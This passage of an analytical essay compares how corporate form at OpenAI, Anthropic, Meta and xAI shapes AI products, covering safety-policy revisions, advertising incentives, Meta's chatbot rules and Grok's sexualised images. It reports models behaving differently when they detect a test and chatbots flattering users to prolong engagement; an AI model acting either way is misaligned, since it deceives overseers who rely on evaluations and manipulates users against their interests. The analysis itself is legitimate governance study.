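The structure may still have helped in a less visible way. Shareholders with enough votes could in principle have amended the trust but did not, which Eldar and Ørberg take as a sign that this power is for emergencies. The PBC form also spared the directors from needing to give a business reason, though a company that markets itself to banks and insurers as trustworthy could easily have found one.

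### Revising the safety policy

Anthropic was less firm about a self-imposed commitment. In 2023 it published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safety tests and safeguards to what its models could do. Two competitors adopted similar policies within months, according to Gadinis.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* explains that some safeguards Anthropic had promised to adopt became "industry-wide recommendations", measures that the company thinks would keep the risk low if every developer took them. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer and one of the seven founders, told *Time* that it no longer made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

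Kaplan's argument has some force. If Anthropic stopped and others did not, the most capable models would come from the companies with the weakest protections. The research organisation GovAI largely agreed with him, noting that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in use. It also preferred an honest statement to a promise that the company would not keep. But GovAI warned that many companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's and might feel free to loosen theirs too.

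Anthropic never put these commitments in its certificate of incorporation, so it could weaken them without a shareholder vote. Earlier versions of the policy called for the board to approve changes in consultation with the trust. It is not publicly known whether any trustee objected, and in February the trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the board.

Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and its legal form could do little about that. Turning down the Pentagon cost the company revenue and put other contracts at risk, but it could keep developing its models. If it had paused development, it could have lost its place among the leading AI companies. As in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the promise is hardest to make when the company would gain most from not making it.

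Anthropic has not taken a firmer position since. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow the development of the most advanced AI only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that it sounds more like a normal company.

Even so, investors have had fair warning. The founders' letter says the company has already given up substantial revenue for safety, and the cover of the S-1 describes the directors' balancing duty. Chandler held craigslist's directors to the legal form they had chosen. By the same reasoning, a shareholder who bought Anthropic's stock after these warnings would find it much harder to complain that the directors had turned down a profitable product. She would also find it hard to complain if they never turned one down again, because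 a warning that the company may forgo profit does not oblige it to.

### Whether any of this reaches users

Anthropic's share structure does not specifically address engagement or users' wellbeing. The directors' balancing duty covers users, as it does at every PBC, but the company's stated public benefit does not mention them. OpenAI's board must at least set profit aside when deciding safety and security questions, though it is unclear whether flattery counts as one.

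The trustees can influence Claude only indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the S-1 expressly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. If Claude became more flattering, the trustees could give advice, or replace three directors in the hope that the new ones would take an interest in the problem. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, they could not order a change to the model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for managers to leave the release of a dangerous model to the board, and a change in Claude's tone is much less likely to reach the board.

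The board may not hear about such a change anyway. Gadinis lists some of the risks that Anthropic describes to investors: its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, it does not monitor every use of them, and it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. He thinks monitoring is the weakest part of the company's governance. Any board would find it hard to detect that a model flatters people slightly more in long private conversations than in tests.

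Anthropic's customers probably do more than its share classes to discourage it from maximising engagement. Gadinis points out that its biggest clients are businesses, which pay for reliable work, and that it has promised to keep advertising out of Claude. A bank, for example, doesn't want its staff to spend longer chatting. This protection could weaken if consumers became a larger part of Anthropic's business.

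The listing improved one user protection on paper. Shareholders can now sue over the balancing duty with a stake of $2 million, down from about $19.3 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. An investor who thinks Claude is harming people can therefore bring a case much more easily, but is no more likely to win it.

She may also find it easier to learn what the directors knew. Gadinis told Ortutay that public companies reveal more partly because so many people ask them questions, and that they answer partly to earn investors' trust. Analysts will certainly ask about revenue and computing costs every quarter, but someone would also have to ask how often Claude agrees with users who are wrong.

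## Advertising in ChatGPT and not in Claude

In early 2026, two Delaware public benefit corporations made opposite decisions about advertising. OpenAI announced on January 16 that it would put ads in ChatGPT, and Anthropic promised on February 4 to keep them out of Claude. Both boards had a balancing duty, so that duty alone can't explain the difference.

### From last resort to $3 billion a year

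At Harvard in May 2024, Sam Altman called advertising in AI "uniquely unsettling" and described it as a last resort for OpenAI. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) treats the company's later change of course as evidence that companies keep voluntary principles only until they become inconvenient. The paper also says OpenAI had spent two years insisting that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI. That goes further than the remarks it cites, because calling advertising a last resort doesn't rule it out.

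By January 2026 OpenAI had strong reasons to want advertising revenue. It had taken in $20 billion in 2025 and expected capital spending of $115 billion by 2029, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) links the decision to OpenAI's wish to diversify its revenue before a stock market listing. The chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, defended the decision by pointing to OpenAI's purpose, telling an audience in Davos that the company wanted AGI to benefit everyone, not just the part of "humanity who can pay", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026).

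The first ads appeared in the United States on February 9. By August 31 they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October.

In early December, Friar put ChatGPT's annualized advertising revenue at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the higher figure followed Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year. OpenAI's total annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, so advertising supplied roughly 4% to 6% of it.

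### Who sees the ads and how OpenAI chooses them

OpenAI set out its advertising rules in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) and added details in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) when the test began.

| Question | OpenAI's rule for the test |
|---|---|
| Who sees ads? | Logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month |
| Who doesn't? | Subscribers to more expensive plans, and anyone who tells OpenAI they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be |
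| Where do ads appear? | Below the answer, with a label, and not near topics such as health, mental health or politics |
| What determines the choice of ad? | The current conversation, past chats and past responses to ads |
| What do advertisers learn? | Totals, such as the number of views and clicks |
| Can users refuse? | They can turn off personalisation, pay for a better plan, or stay on the free plan with fewer daily messages |

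OpenAI committed to some of these rules more firmly than others. It promised that answers would always remain independent of ads, that conversations would stay private and that users would keep control. It described the limits on minors and sensitive subjects as applying "during our test" and said it would expand as its safeguards matured. It also promised always to offer a paid plan without ads, but did not rule out extending ads to other paid plans.

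The limit on sensitive subjects applies to where an ad appears. Neither announcement rules out using a conversation about someone's health to choose an ad that appears later beside a recipe.

OpenAI keeps the system that picks ads apart from the one that writes answers. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the ad system turns the conversation into search queries, looks for ads that roughly match, and uses a language model to select candidates. The candidates then compete in an auction, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). In February, OpenAI had said it would put the most relevant ad first. An auction can still take relevance into account, but presumably the advertiser's bid now matters too.

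OpenAI's promise to keep ads separate from ChatGPT's answers addresses the fear that advertisers could buy recommendations. In December 2025 there were reports that its models might favour sponsored products in their answers, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* (2026). If OpenAI keeps its promise, a hotel can't pay to have ChatGPT recommend it.

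An answer can serve OpenAI's advertising business even if no advertiser influenced it. For example, ChatGPT may give a flattering reply to a man who has quarrelled with his sister. If he enjoys it and keeps talking, OpenAI has more chances to show him ads. Keeping ads separate from answers does not remove this incentive, because it works through the targets OpenAI gives its product teams and the behaviour it rewards in training.

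OpenAI addressed this problem in its January announcement, writing "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and adding that it put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. The promise is valuable, but it covers only time, not messages or return visits. When OpenAI described the same principle in February, it left out the sentence about time spent, although it referred readers back to the January version. Outsiders also have no easy way to check what a product team is optimising for.

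In March, OpenAI reported early results from its pilot, saying it had seen "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that people rarely dismissed the ads. It gave no figures, and a low dismissal rate could mean either that people like the ads or that they scroll past them. Trust is also a weak measure of whether a chatbot serves its users, because participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted the flattering chatbot more.

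Even a careful experiment could miss the most important effect advertising might have, which is on how a company trains its models. If OpenAI hid ads from a random half of its free users for a year, it would learn whether seeing ads bothers people or drives them away. But both halves would be using the same model, so comparing them would not reveal whether advertising had led the company to train a model that people use more compulsively. To detect that, researchers would have to compare successive models, and many other things change between one model and the next.

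### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives several reasons for refusing ads. People tell chatbots more than they type into a search engine, and an appreciable share of conversations with Claude are sensitive or personal. If a user mentions that he sleeps badly, a chatbot without ads has no reason to look for anything but the cause, while one with ads might also look for something to sell him. Anthropic adds that companies that introduce advertising tend to loosen the limits they first set on it as ad revenue becomes part of their targets.

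Anthropic's most relevant argument for ChatGPT's case is that even ads kept separate from the answers would give Anthropic a reason to increase the time people spend with Claude and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. Only OpenAI's promise about time spent answers this objection, not its rules on labels and privacy.

Anthropic's statement was also marketing. The company released it alongside a Super Bowl commercial mocking chatbots with ads, as Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) reports. Altman called the commercial "clearly dishonest" because OpenAI's rules forbade the kind of ads it showed. He also said that Anthropic sold "an expensive product to rich people", according to PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*. The second criticism was unfair in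 one respect, since Claude also has a free version, but ChatGPT serves far more people who pay nothing.

Very little binds Anthropic to its promise. The public benefit stated in Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention advertising, so the directors could allow ads without changing the company's purpose. They could defend the decision much as Friar did, by arguing that ads would let more people use Claude. In the February statement, Anthropic allowed that it might change its mind, and promised only to be "transparent about our reasons" if it did. Consumer-protection law would probably stop the company from secretly selling placements in a product it calls ad-free, but Anthropic could announce a new policy and sell them openly.

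The commercial may protect the promise better than anything in Anthropic's legal documents. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a founder who would suffer more from a damaged reputation delivers better quality, and Anthropic spent a good deal of money on a commercial that would make a reversal embarrassing. So far it has kept its word. The prospectus it filed in October included no advertising tier or sponsored answers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

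Anthropic wants Claude to help people shop, and eventually to handle purchases from start to finish. It says the user, never an advertiser, should initiate these interactions. Its statement doesn't mention commissions, which would give the company a reason to prefer that a user who sleeps badly buys a mattress.

### What each way of charging rewards

Anthropic writes that when someone asks for advice on what to buy, "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer". This claim is too favorable to subscriptions and usage charges, which have their own faults.

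Suppose a user gets 10 replies a day from a chatbot, and each reply costs the company 0.2 cents to produce. The company then has the chatbot end its replies with a tempting question, and the user starts getting 15 replies a day without getting any more help. Over a 30-day month, her replies rise from 300 to 450, and the company's cost rises from $0.60 to $0.90.

The table uses invented prices to show what this change is worth under three ways of charging. In the first, every fifth reply carries an ad that earns 2 cents. In the second, she pays $20 a month, and in the third, half a cent per reply.

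| Way of charging | Revenue, 300 replies | Profit, 300 replies | Revenue, 450 replies | Profit, 450 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $1.20 | $0.60 | $1.80 | $0.90 |
| Subscription | $20.00 | $19.40 | $20.00 | $19.10 |
| Usage charge | $1.50 | $0.90 | $2.25 | $1.35 |

The longer conversations bring in 50% more profit under both advertising and usage charges. With usage charges, the customer pays 50% more for the same help, so she has good reason to complain. Advertisers pay for the extra replies willingly, because they get 30 more chances to sell her something.

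Customers do complain about usage charges. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies questioning how much they spend on Claude. It cites a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% of those reporting on their savings from AI put them below 10%. A supplier with customers like these would be unwise to make its answers longer than necessary, but customers can only object to waste they can see. If an AI agent works on a program for six hours, it may be very hard to tell whether four would have been enough. Hansmann had this sort of problem in mind when he wrote about contracts that fail.

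A company that sells subscriptions can profit from the tempting questions if they reduce cancellations. Its incentives seem the best only when one looks just at the 30 cents a month that the longer conversations add to the cost of serving each subscriber. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average one stays for 10 months and brings in a profit of $194. If the questions become a habit and only 8% cancel, the average subscriber stays for 12.5 months and brings in about $239, even after the added cost. The company gains as much from a subscriber who feels unable to leave as from one who is delighted with the product. Some people felt they had lost a friend when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, and a subscription business has a strong financial incentive to keep customers that attached.

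Subscriptions also encourage a company to neglect people who don't pay. The free user in the example costs the company 60 cents a month without ads and earns it 60 cents with them, so a company without ads has a reason to limit her messages or press her to subscribe. OpenAI's argument that advertising widens access is therefore serious, and someone who can't afford $20 a month may well prefer a good chatbot with ads to a poor one without them.

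Advertising revenue per person is small. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 100 million pay. If OpenAI's $3 billion a year in advertising revenue came entirely from the other 1.1 billion, it would be about $2.70 each. This figure is rough, because some paying users see ads and many free users don't. But with so many users, slight changes in use are worth a lot. If advertising revenue rose in proportion to use, 5% more conversation would bring in about $150 million a year, three times the $50 million from the more flattering chatbot in the earlier example.

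### OpenAI changes its main measure

On December 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told employees in a memo that "time-discounted revenue", the present value of the money OpenAI expects to earn, would replace the number of users as the company's most important measure. 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's report on the memo, adds that Brockman wanted staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before going ahead with it, and to aim for results within about six months on most projects. OpenAI had just fallen about 20% short of its revenue target for the quarter.

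The change could help users if a team responsible for revenue works on tools that businesses will pay for, rather than on increasing daily visits, which the October 2025 growth target rewarded.

The new measure is more worrying for people on the free plan. They bring in money mainly by seeing ads or subscribing, so a team can raise revenue by getting them to do more of either. Users' regret also tends to come later, when discounting gives revenue less weight, so a chatbot that erodes people's trust over three years could look very good after six months.

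*OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Brockman also told staff to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission". OpenAI has not withdrawn its January promise to put users' trust ahead of revenue. A company can pursue revenue within such limits, but employees will hear about the revenue figure constantly, and someone will have to speak up for the limits.

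### Customers or corporate form

The simplest explanation for the two decisions is that the companies had different customers. When OpenAI announced its ads, about 60% of its revenue came from consumers and 40% from businesses, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. PitchBook's *Q2 2026 Anthropic The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue by June. Ads would have little value when a program, rather than a person, uses Claude, for example to check invoices.

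Refusing ads therefore cost Anthropic little. If Claude had 50 million free users and could earn the same $2.70 a year from each, ads would bring in $135 million a year. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate. The ads would add about 0.2% to that, and they might lose Anthropic more than they earned if corporate customers thought less of the product. Even with ten times as many free users, the gain would be only 2%.

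The number of free users is a better explanation than the share of revenue from businesses for why ChatGPT carries ads and Claude does not. By August, businesses supplied most of OpenAI's revenue too, yet it kept expanding its advertising. The revenue share is only a rough guide to what ads are worth, because OpenAI still had about a billion people using ChatGPT without paying, and selling more software to businesses did not make those people any cheaper to serve.

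Conviction may also have mattered. Anthropic was losing money when it made its promise, with an operating loss of roughly $1.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 by Rijo's estimate, and a company in that position might have kept the option of selling ads. Its leaders may sincerely dislike advertising, and they may also have seen that the promise would appeal to banks and software companies. Both motives favored the same decision, so it isn't possible to tell from the decision which was stronger.

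The public benefit corporation (PBC) form, by contrast, allowed OpenAI to put ads in ChatGPT and Anthropic to keep them out of Claude. OpenAI announced its ads 80 days after it became a PBC, which shows that the form alone does not keep advertising out of a chatbot. Both companies justified their choices by the public benefit of wider access. OpenAI would pay for access with ads, while Anthropic wanted to widen it "without selling our users' attention or data". Delaware's lenient standard would almost certainly have protected either board.

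The form may still have had some effect. Suppose a company with a huge free audience has a 90% chance of adopting ads and a company that sells mainly to businesses has a 10% chance. If the form makes no difference, there is an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) that the first company adopts ads and the second doesn't. If the form halves each company's chance, the same outcome has a chance of about 43% (0.45 × 0.95). This outcome, which is what happened, is therefore about twice as likely if the form makes no difference, which is weak evidence against a large effect.

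OpenAI's corporate form might also have affected its advertising rules rather than its decision to run ads. Its limits on advertising to minors and around sensitive subjects could be stricter than an ordinary corporation would have chosen, or they could be what any company would do to avoid a scandal. Meta, an ordinary corporation, also uses conversations with its chatbot for advertising, but it differs from OpenAI in so many other ways that comparing their rules wouldn't show the effect of corporate form. In their announcements, the companies don't credit OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's trust with any part in the decisions.

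Anthropic's promise has not been seriously tested, because keeping it has cost the company so little. Keeping it would cost more if Claude attracted several hundred million free users while sales to businesses stalled. Anthropic's growth has already slowed, and it returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, but advertising would be an odd way to raise money for a company that gets four fifths of its revenue from businesses.

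## Meta and xAI, where no public purpose binds the board

Directors at OpenAI and Anthropic have to weigh the public's interests. Meta and xAI come closer to showing what happens without that duty. Meta has always been an ordinary corporation. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, began as a benefit corporation, gave up that status after 14 months and is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

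### Mark Zuckerberg's votes

Meta has two classes of shares, an arrangement that The Next Web (2026) calls common among large American technology companies. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. Meta's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, owns nearly all the Class B shares, so he has around 60% of the votes while owning about 13% of the company.

Mark Zuckerberg can choose Meta's directors, and the institutions that own most of its publicly traded shares cannot remove him. If he turned down a more flattering chatbot that would earn Meta another $50 million a year, his share of the loss would be about $6.5 million a year. Other investors would bear the rest and could do little except sell their shares.

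Zuckerberg's votes protect him just as well if he approves the change. Meta has no stated public benefit, and its directors need to consider harm to users only when it affects the company's value, as *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* confirmed. Zuckerberg is free from the kind of investor pressure Etsy's chief executive faced, but he doesn't have to persuade anyone that he is using this freedom well. Anthropic's founders are about as free from that pressure, but they share control of the board with a trust.

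### Who approved the chatbot rules

On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, defined what behaviour staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's chatbots. The rules let a chatbot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the Reuters story as carried by Global News. However, they forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

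Rules like these shape the training of the model, which is the last step between a board and a chatbot's reply. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved these rules. Reuters did not report that any director had seen them, and a public benefit corporation's board could easily have missed them too.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He also admitted that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. So many people had approved the document that an error is a little hard to believe, though reviewers could have missed a few examples in 200 pages. According to the document, the answers it permitted were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The document is good evidence of what Meta tolerated, but it doesn't show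 that anyone wanted chatbots to flirt with children or expected to make money from it.

Meta removed the passages about children after Reuters sent it questions that August. Senator Edward Markey had written to Zuckerberg about the company's chatbots almost two years earlier. After the Reuters story ran, he complained in his office's *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* that Meta had not revised the rules until the story made them public. Meta had acted slightly sooner, once it knew the story was coming. It left unchanged other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it refused to release the new version, so outsiders could not check the corrections.

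Meta then set further limits for teenagers. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* reports that the update also restricted romantic conversations. In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version.

### Ads based on conversations

Meta also found a way to make money from conversations that contain no advertising. It announced in October 2025 that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they saw on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said this would make recommendations more relevant. In its example, someone who chats about hiking might later see an ad for hiking boots.

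OpenAI earns advertising money only while a user has ChatGPT open. Meta can earn it for weeks after a short conversation if the user reveals something an advertiser would like to know. Meta therefore has less reason than OpenAI to prolong conversations, but more reason to build a chatbot that users will confide in. Users would probably confide more in a flattering chatbot, since participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted flattering replies more.

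Meta has no balancing duty, but its promise about sensitive subjects is in one respect stronger than OpenAI's. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to target ads, while OpenAI's announcements did not rule this out. Users have to take both companies at their word.

The new policy did not at first apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, probably because of their stricter privacy laws. A user in Chicago lacked the protection that a user in Paris got from her government, although both used the same chatbot and the same board of directors oversaw it.

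### A jury finds engagement design harmful

Zuckerberg's votes do not protect Meta from lawsuits by users. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming the health of a young woman, who said she had become addicted as a child, by making their services addictive. The jury decided that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

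In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, so a higher court may still overturn the verdict. The case concerned social networks, and a court might treat a chatbot differently.

Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* puts the verdict at $6 million, which Meta takes in within half an hour. But many similar verdicts could change what a profit-seeking board decides. The more flattering chatbot in the earlier example brings in $50 million a year. If nine of its 100,000 harmed users won such a verdict each year, the company would owe $54 million, and a board that cared only about shareholders would have to reject the flattery.

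Lawsuits can make a company consider people its directors owe no duty to. They work best when the harm is severe and provable. The man who sent his sister an angry message would have trouble persuading a jury that a chatbot had damaged his health, and his sister would have even more trouble. A case can also take years, and the company keeps the revenue in the meantime.

There is also a risk of going too far. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company that puts growth ahead of safety, but warns people who welcomed the verdicts to think about what they were cheering for. A jury has to distinguish compulsion from ordinary usefulness. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*, describes another trial that opened in August, in which damages could be much larger, as much as $1 trillion.

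### xAI gives up its public purpose

SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's business portal, shows that X.AI Corp. was formed on March 9, 2023. Peterson reported in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal* that Musk had organised it as a benefit corporation. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* quotes the company's stated purpose, which was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada requires roughly the same purpose of every benefit corporation, so the statement did not commit xAI to anything specific.

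xAI dropped its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was then in a legal fight with OpenAI over OpenAI's public purpose. xAI is not known to have explained its decision.

Hardly anyone noticed that xAI had stopped being a Nevada benefit corporation. More than a year later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, still listed it as one. The institute also wrongly said that Nevada law lets the attorney general sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission. Ordinary users had little chance of learning about a change that a specialist watchdog missed.

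xAI then disappeared into larger companies. The table sets its legal history beside its main products.

| Date | Legal form or owner | Product |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | xAI formed in Nevada | |
| November 2023 | Benefit corporation | Grok begins to reach users of X, Musk's social network |
| May 2024 | Benefit status dropped | |
| March 2025 | xAI acquires X | |
| July 2025 | Ordinary corporation | Grok gains companion characters |
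| December 2025 | Ordinary corporation | All users can generate and edit images |
| January 2026 | Ordinary corporation | xAI restricts images after a scandal |
| February 2026 | SpaceX acquires xAI | |
| June 2026 | SpaceX lists on the stock market | |

SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation. Its shares began trading on June 12, and the offering raised about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX (2026). SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Musk would have about 82% of the votes, and the share counts in the filing imply that he owns nearly half of the stock. If SpaceX gave up $50 million a year by making Grok less flattering, Musk would bear about $23 million of the loss, well above what the OpenAI Foundation would lose in the same position.

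Shareholders can do very little about Musk's decisions. Anyone who wants to sue SpaceX's directors on the company's behalf must hold, alone or with others, 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. That is almost 6% of the stock Musk does not own. A federal court has enforced a similar threshold at another Texas corporation. Anthropic's shareholders need only $2 million worth of stock to sue over the balancing duty, which SpaceX's directors do not have.

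### Companions and sexualised images

Ani, the best known of Grok's companions, is an animated character who flirts with users and becomes more intimate the longer they keep talking, a design that openly rewards return visits. The Federal Trade Commission has asked several companies, including xAI, how they tested the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. xAI is not known to have withdrawn any of its characters in response.

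Grok's image features caused much more trouble. Soon after xAI opened them to everyone in late December 2025, people on X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. Some of the images appeared to show children. Satter, Wang and Dastin cite one group of researchers who estimated there were about 3 million sexualised images.

Musk at first laughed at some of them. He also praised the growth in X's user numbers during the scandal (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). He later said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made with Grok.

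Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and other countries started investigations. xAI responded by limiting image generation and editing to paying users. On January 14 it confirmed a further restriction on editing photographs of real people (Delouya and Gold, *Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*). California's attorney general had opened an investigation the same day (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026), and two days later he ordered xAI to stop.

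Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23 under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that, despite the restrictions, users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website, and that limiting the feature to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable", as quoted in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026). The state also says that the company instructed Grok in writing to "assume good intent".

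xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames the people who made the images. It says they broke its terms of service and worked hard to get around its safeguards, and that it "acted promptly" to tighten them, according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. It has sued some of those users itself. The company has a point that they bear much of the blame. But SpaceX's prospectus acknowledged that Grok's "Spicy" image mode brought a higher risk of nonconsensual imagery, and offered the mode to give users "greater flexibility and control".

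Musk still supported the idea behind it in March 2026, when he said that "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine", according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*. Actors in an R-rated film have agreed to appear in it, so his standard does not address the consent of people in other photographs.

### Whether the change of form mattered

xAI introduced both the companions and the image features after it gave up its benefit status. That order makes it tempting to blame the change, but the evidence for a connection is thin. The companions arrived 14 months later and the open image tools 19 months later. According to Virginia's lawsuit, xAI had advertised Grok from the beginning as willing to answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". It was a benefit corporation at the time.

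If xAI had kept the status, the women in the photographs still could not have sued over the directors' duties, and Musk would still have controlled the company. The directors would have had to consider the harm to the community, but they could have decided that wide creative freedom outweighed it.

The annual report that Nevada requires might have made a small difference, because an embarrassing omission from it in early 2026 would have attracted attention. Dropping the benefit status may also reflect Musk's priorities. If the same priorities led him to allow looser image tools, the two decisions share a cause, though neither led to the other. This reverses the earlier example, in which caring founders choose the benefit form.

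An ordinary corporation does not have to build such a tool, either. Virginia argues that most major AI developers designed their products to prevent sexualised images. Few of those developers have a stated public purpose, so some ordinary companies must have adopted the safeguards that Virginia says xAI declined.

### What made the companies act

| Product or practice | Pressure | Company's response |
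|---|---|---|
| Meta's rules on romantic chats with children | Reuters' questions | Removed the passages, then added limits for teenagers |
| Meta's use of conversations for ads | Privacy law in some countries | Left those countries out at first |
| Meta's design of its social networks | A jury verdict | Appealed |
| Grok's companions | A federal inquiry | No known withdrawal |
| Grok's sexualised images | Public outcry, bans and investigations | Limited images to subscribers, then restricted edits of real people |

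Reporters got the quickest results. Meta removed its rules on children within weeks of receiving questions, perhaps because nobody at the company was willing to defend them in public. Embarrassment had less effect on Musk, who at first treated the images as a joke and the extra users as good news. xAI imposed restrictions only after governments became involved, though outrage, bans and investigations came so close together that it is impossible to tell which mattered most.

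The image scandal is also harder for a market to correct than OpenAI's flattery problem. Users of the flattering GPT-4o complained because the product had become worse for them. But many people who used Grok to undress strangers in images got what they asked for, and the harm fell on women who might never have used it. Those women could not cancel a subscription, so the reputation and competition that Glaeser and Shleifer rely on did little for them.

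State officials could act for those women under ordinary law, whatever xAI's corporate form. Thirty-five attorneys general, including those of Nevada and Delaware, joined a letter to the company. They demanded that xAI make Grok incapable of producing such images, remove the existing ones and let every X user decide whether Grok may edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's office in *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. Nevada's attorney general did not need power over xAI's old public purpose to demand this.

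Apple and Google could have acted even faster by removing Grok and X from their app stores, as American lawmakers urged them to. SpaceX's prospectus mentions removal only as a possibility. Apple and Google can threaten to remove the apps of any company that depends on them, but they answer to their own shareholders and choose when to make that threat.

Investors did not force the change, as far as anyone knows, and they still put money into SpaceX despite the scandal. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) reports that the company had reserved more than $500 million for possible litigation losses. That is about 0.6% of what it raised in June, although further penalties may follow. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, so 20,000 violations would cost $50 million.

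Neither company's directors are known to have stopped any of these products. SpaceX's directors would find it especially hard to stop one over the objections of Musk, who is both chairman and chief executive. Only holders of the ten-vote Class B shares can remove him from either position, and he owns most of those shares. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, were able to dismiss Sam Altman, though he returned a few days later.

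## Measured behaviour of chatbots under different corporate forms

If a company's legal form affects its products, chatbots from companies with a public purpose should respond to the same messages differently from other chatbots. Since 2025, several research groups have sent identical messages to many chatbots, mostly to study other questions, and their results allow a rough comparison.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

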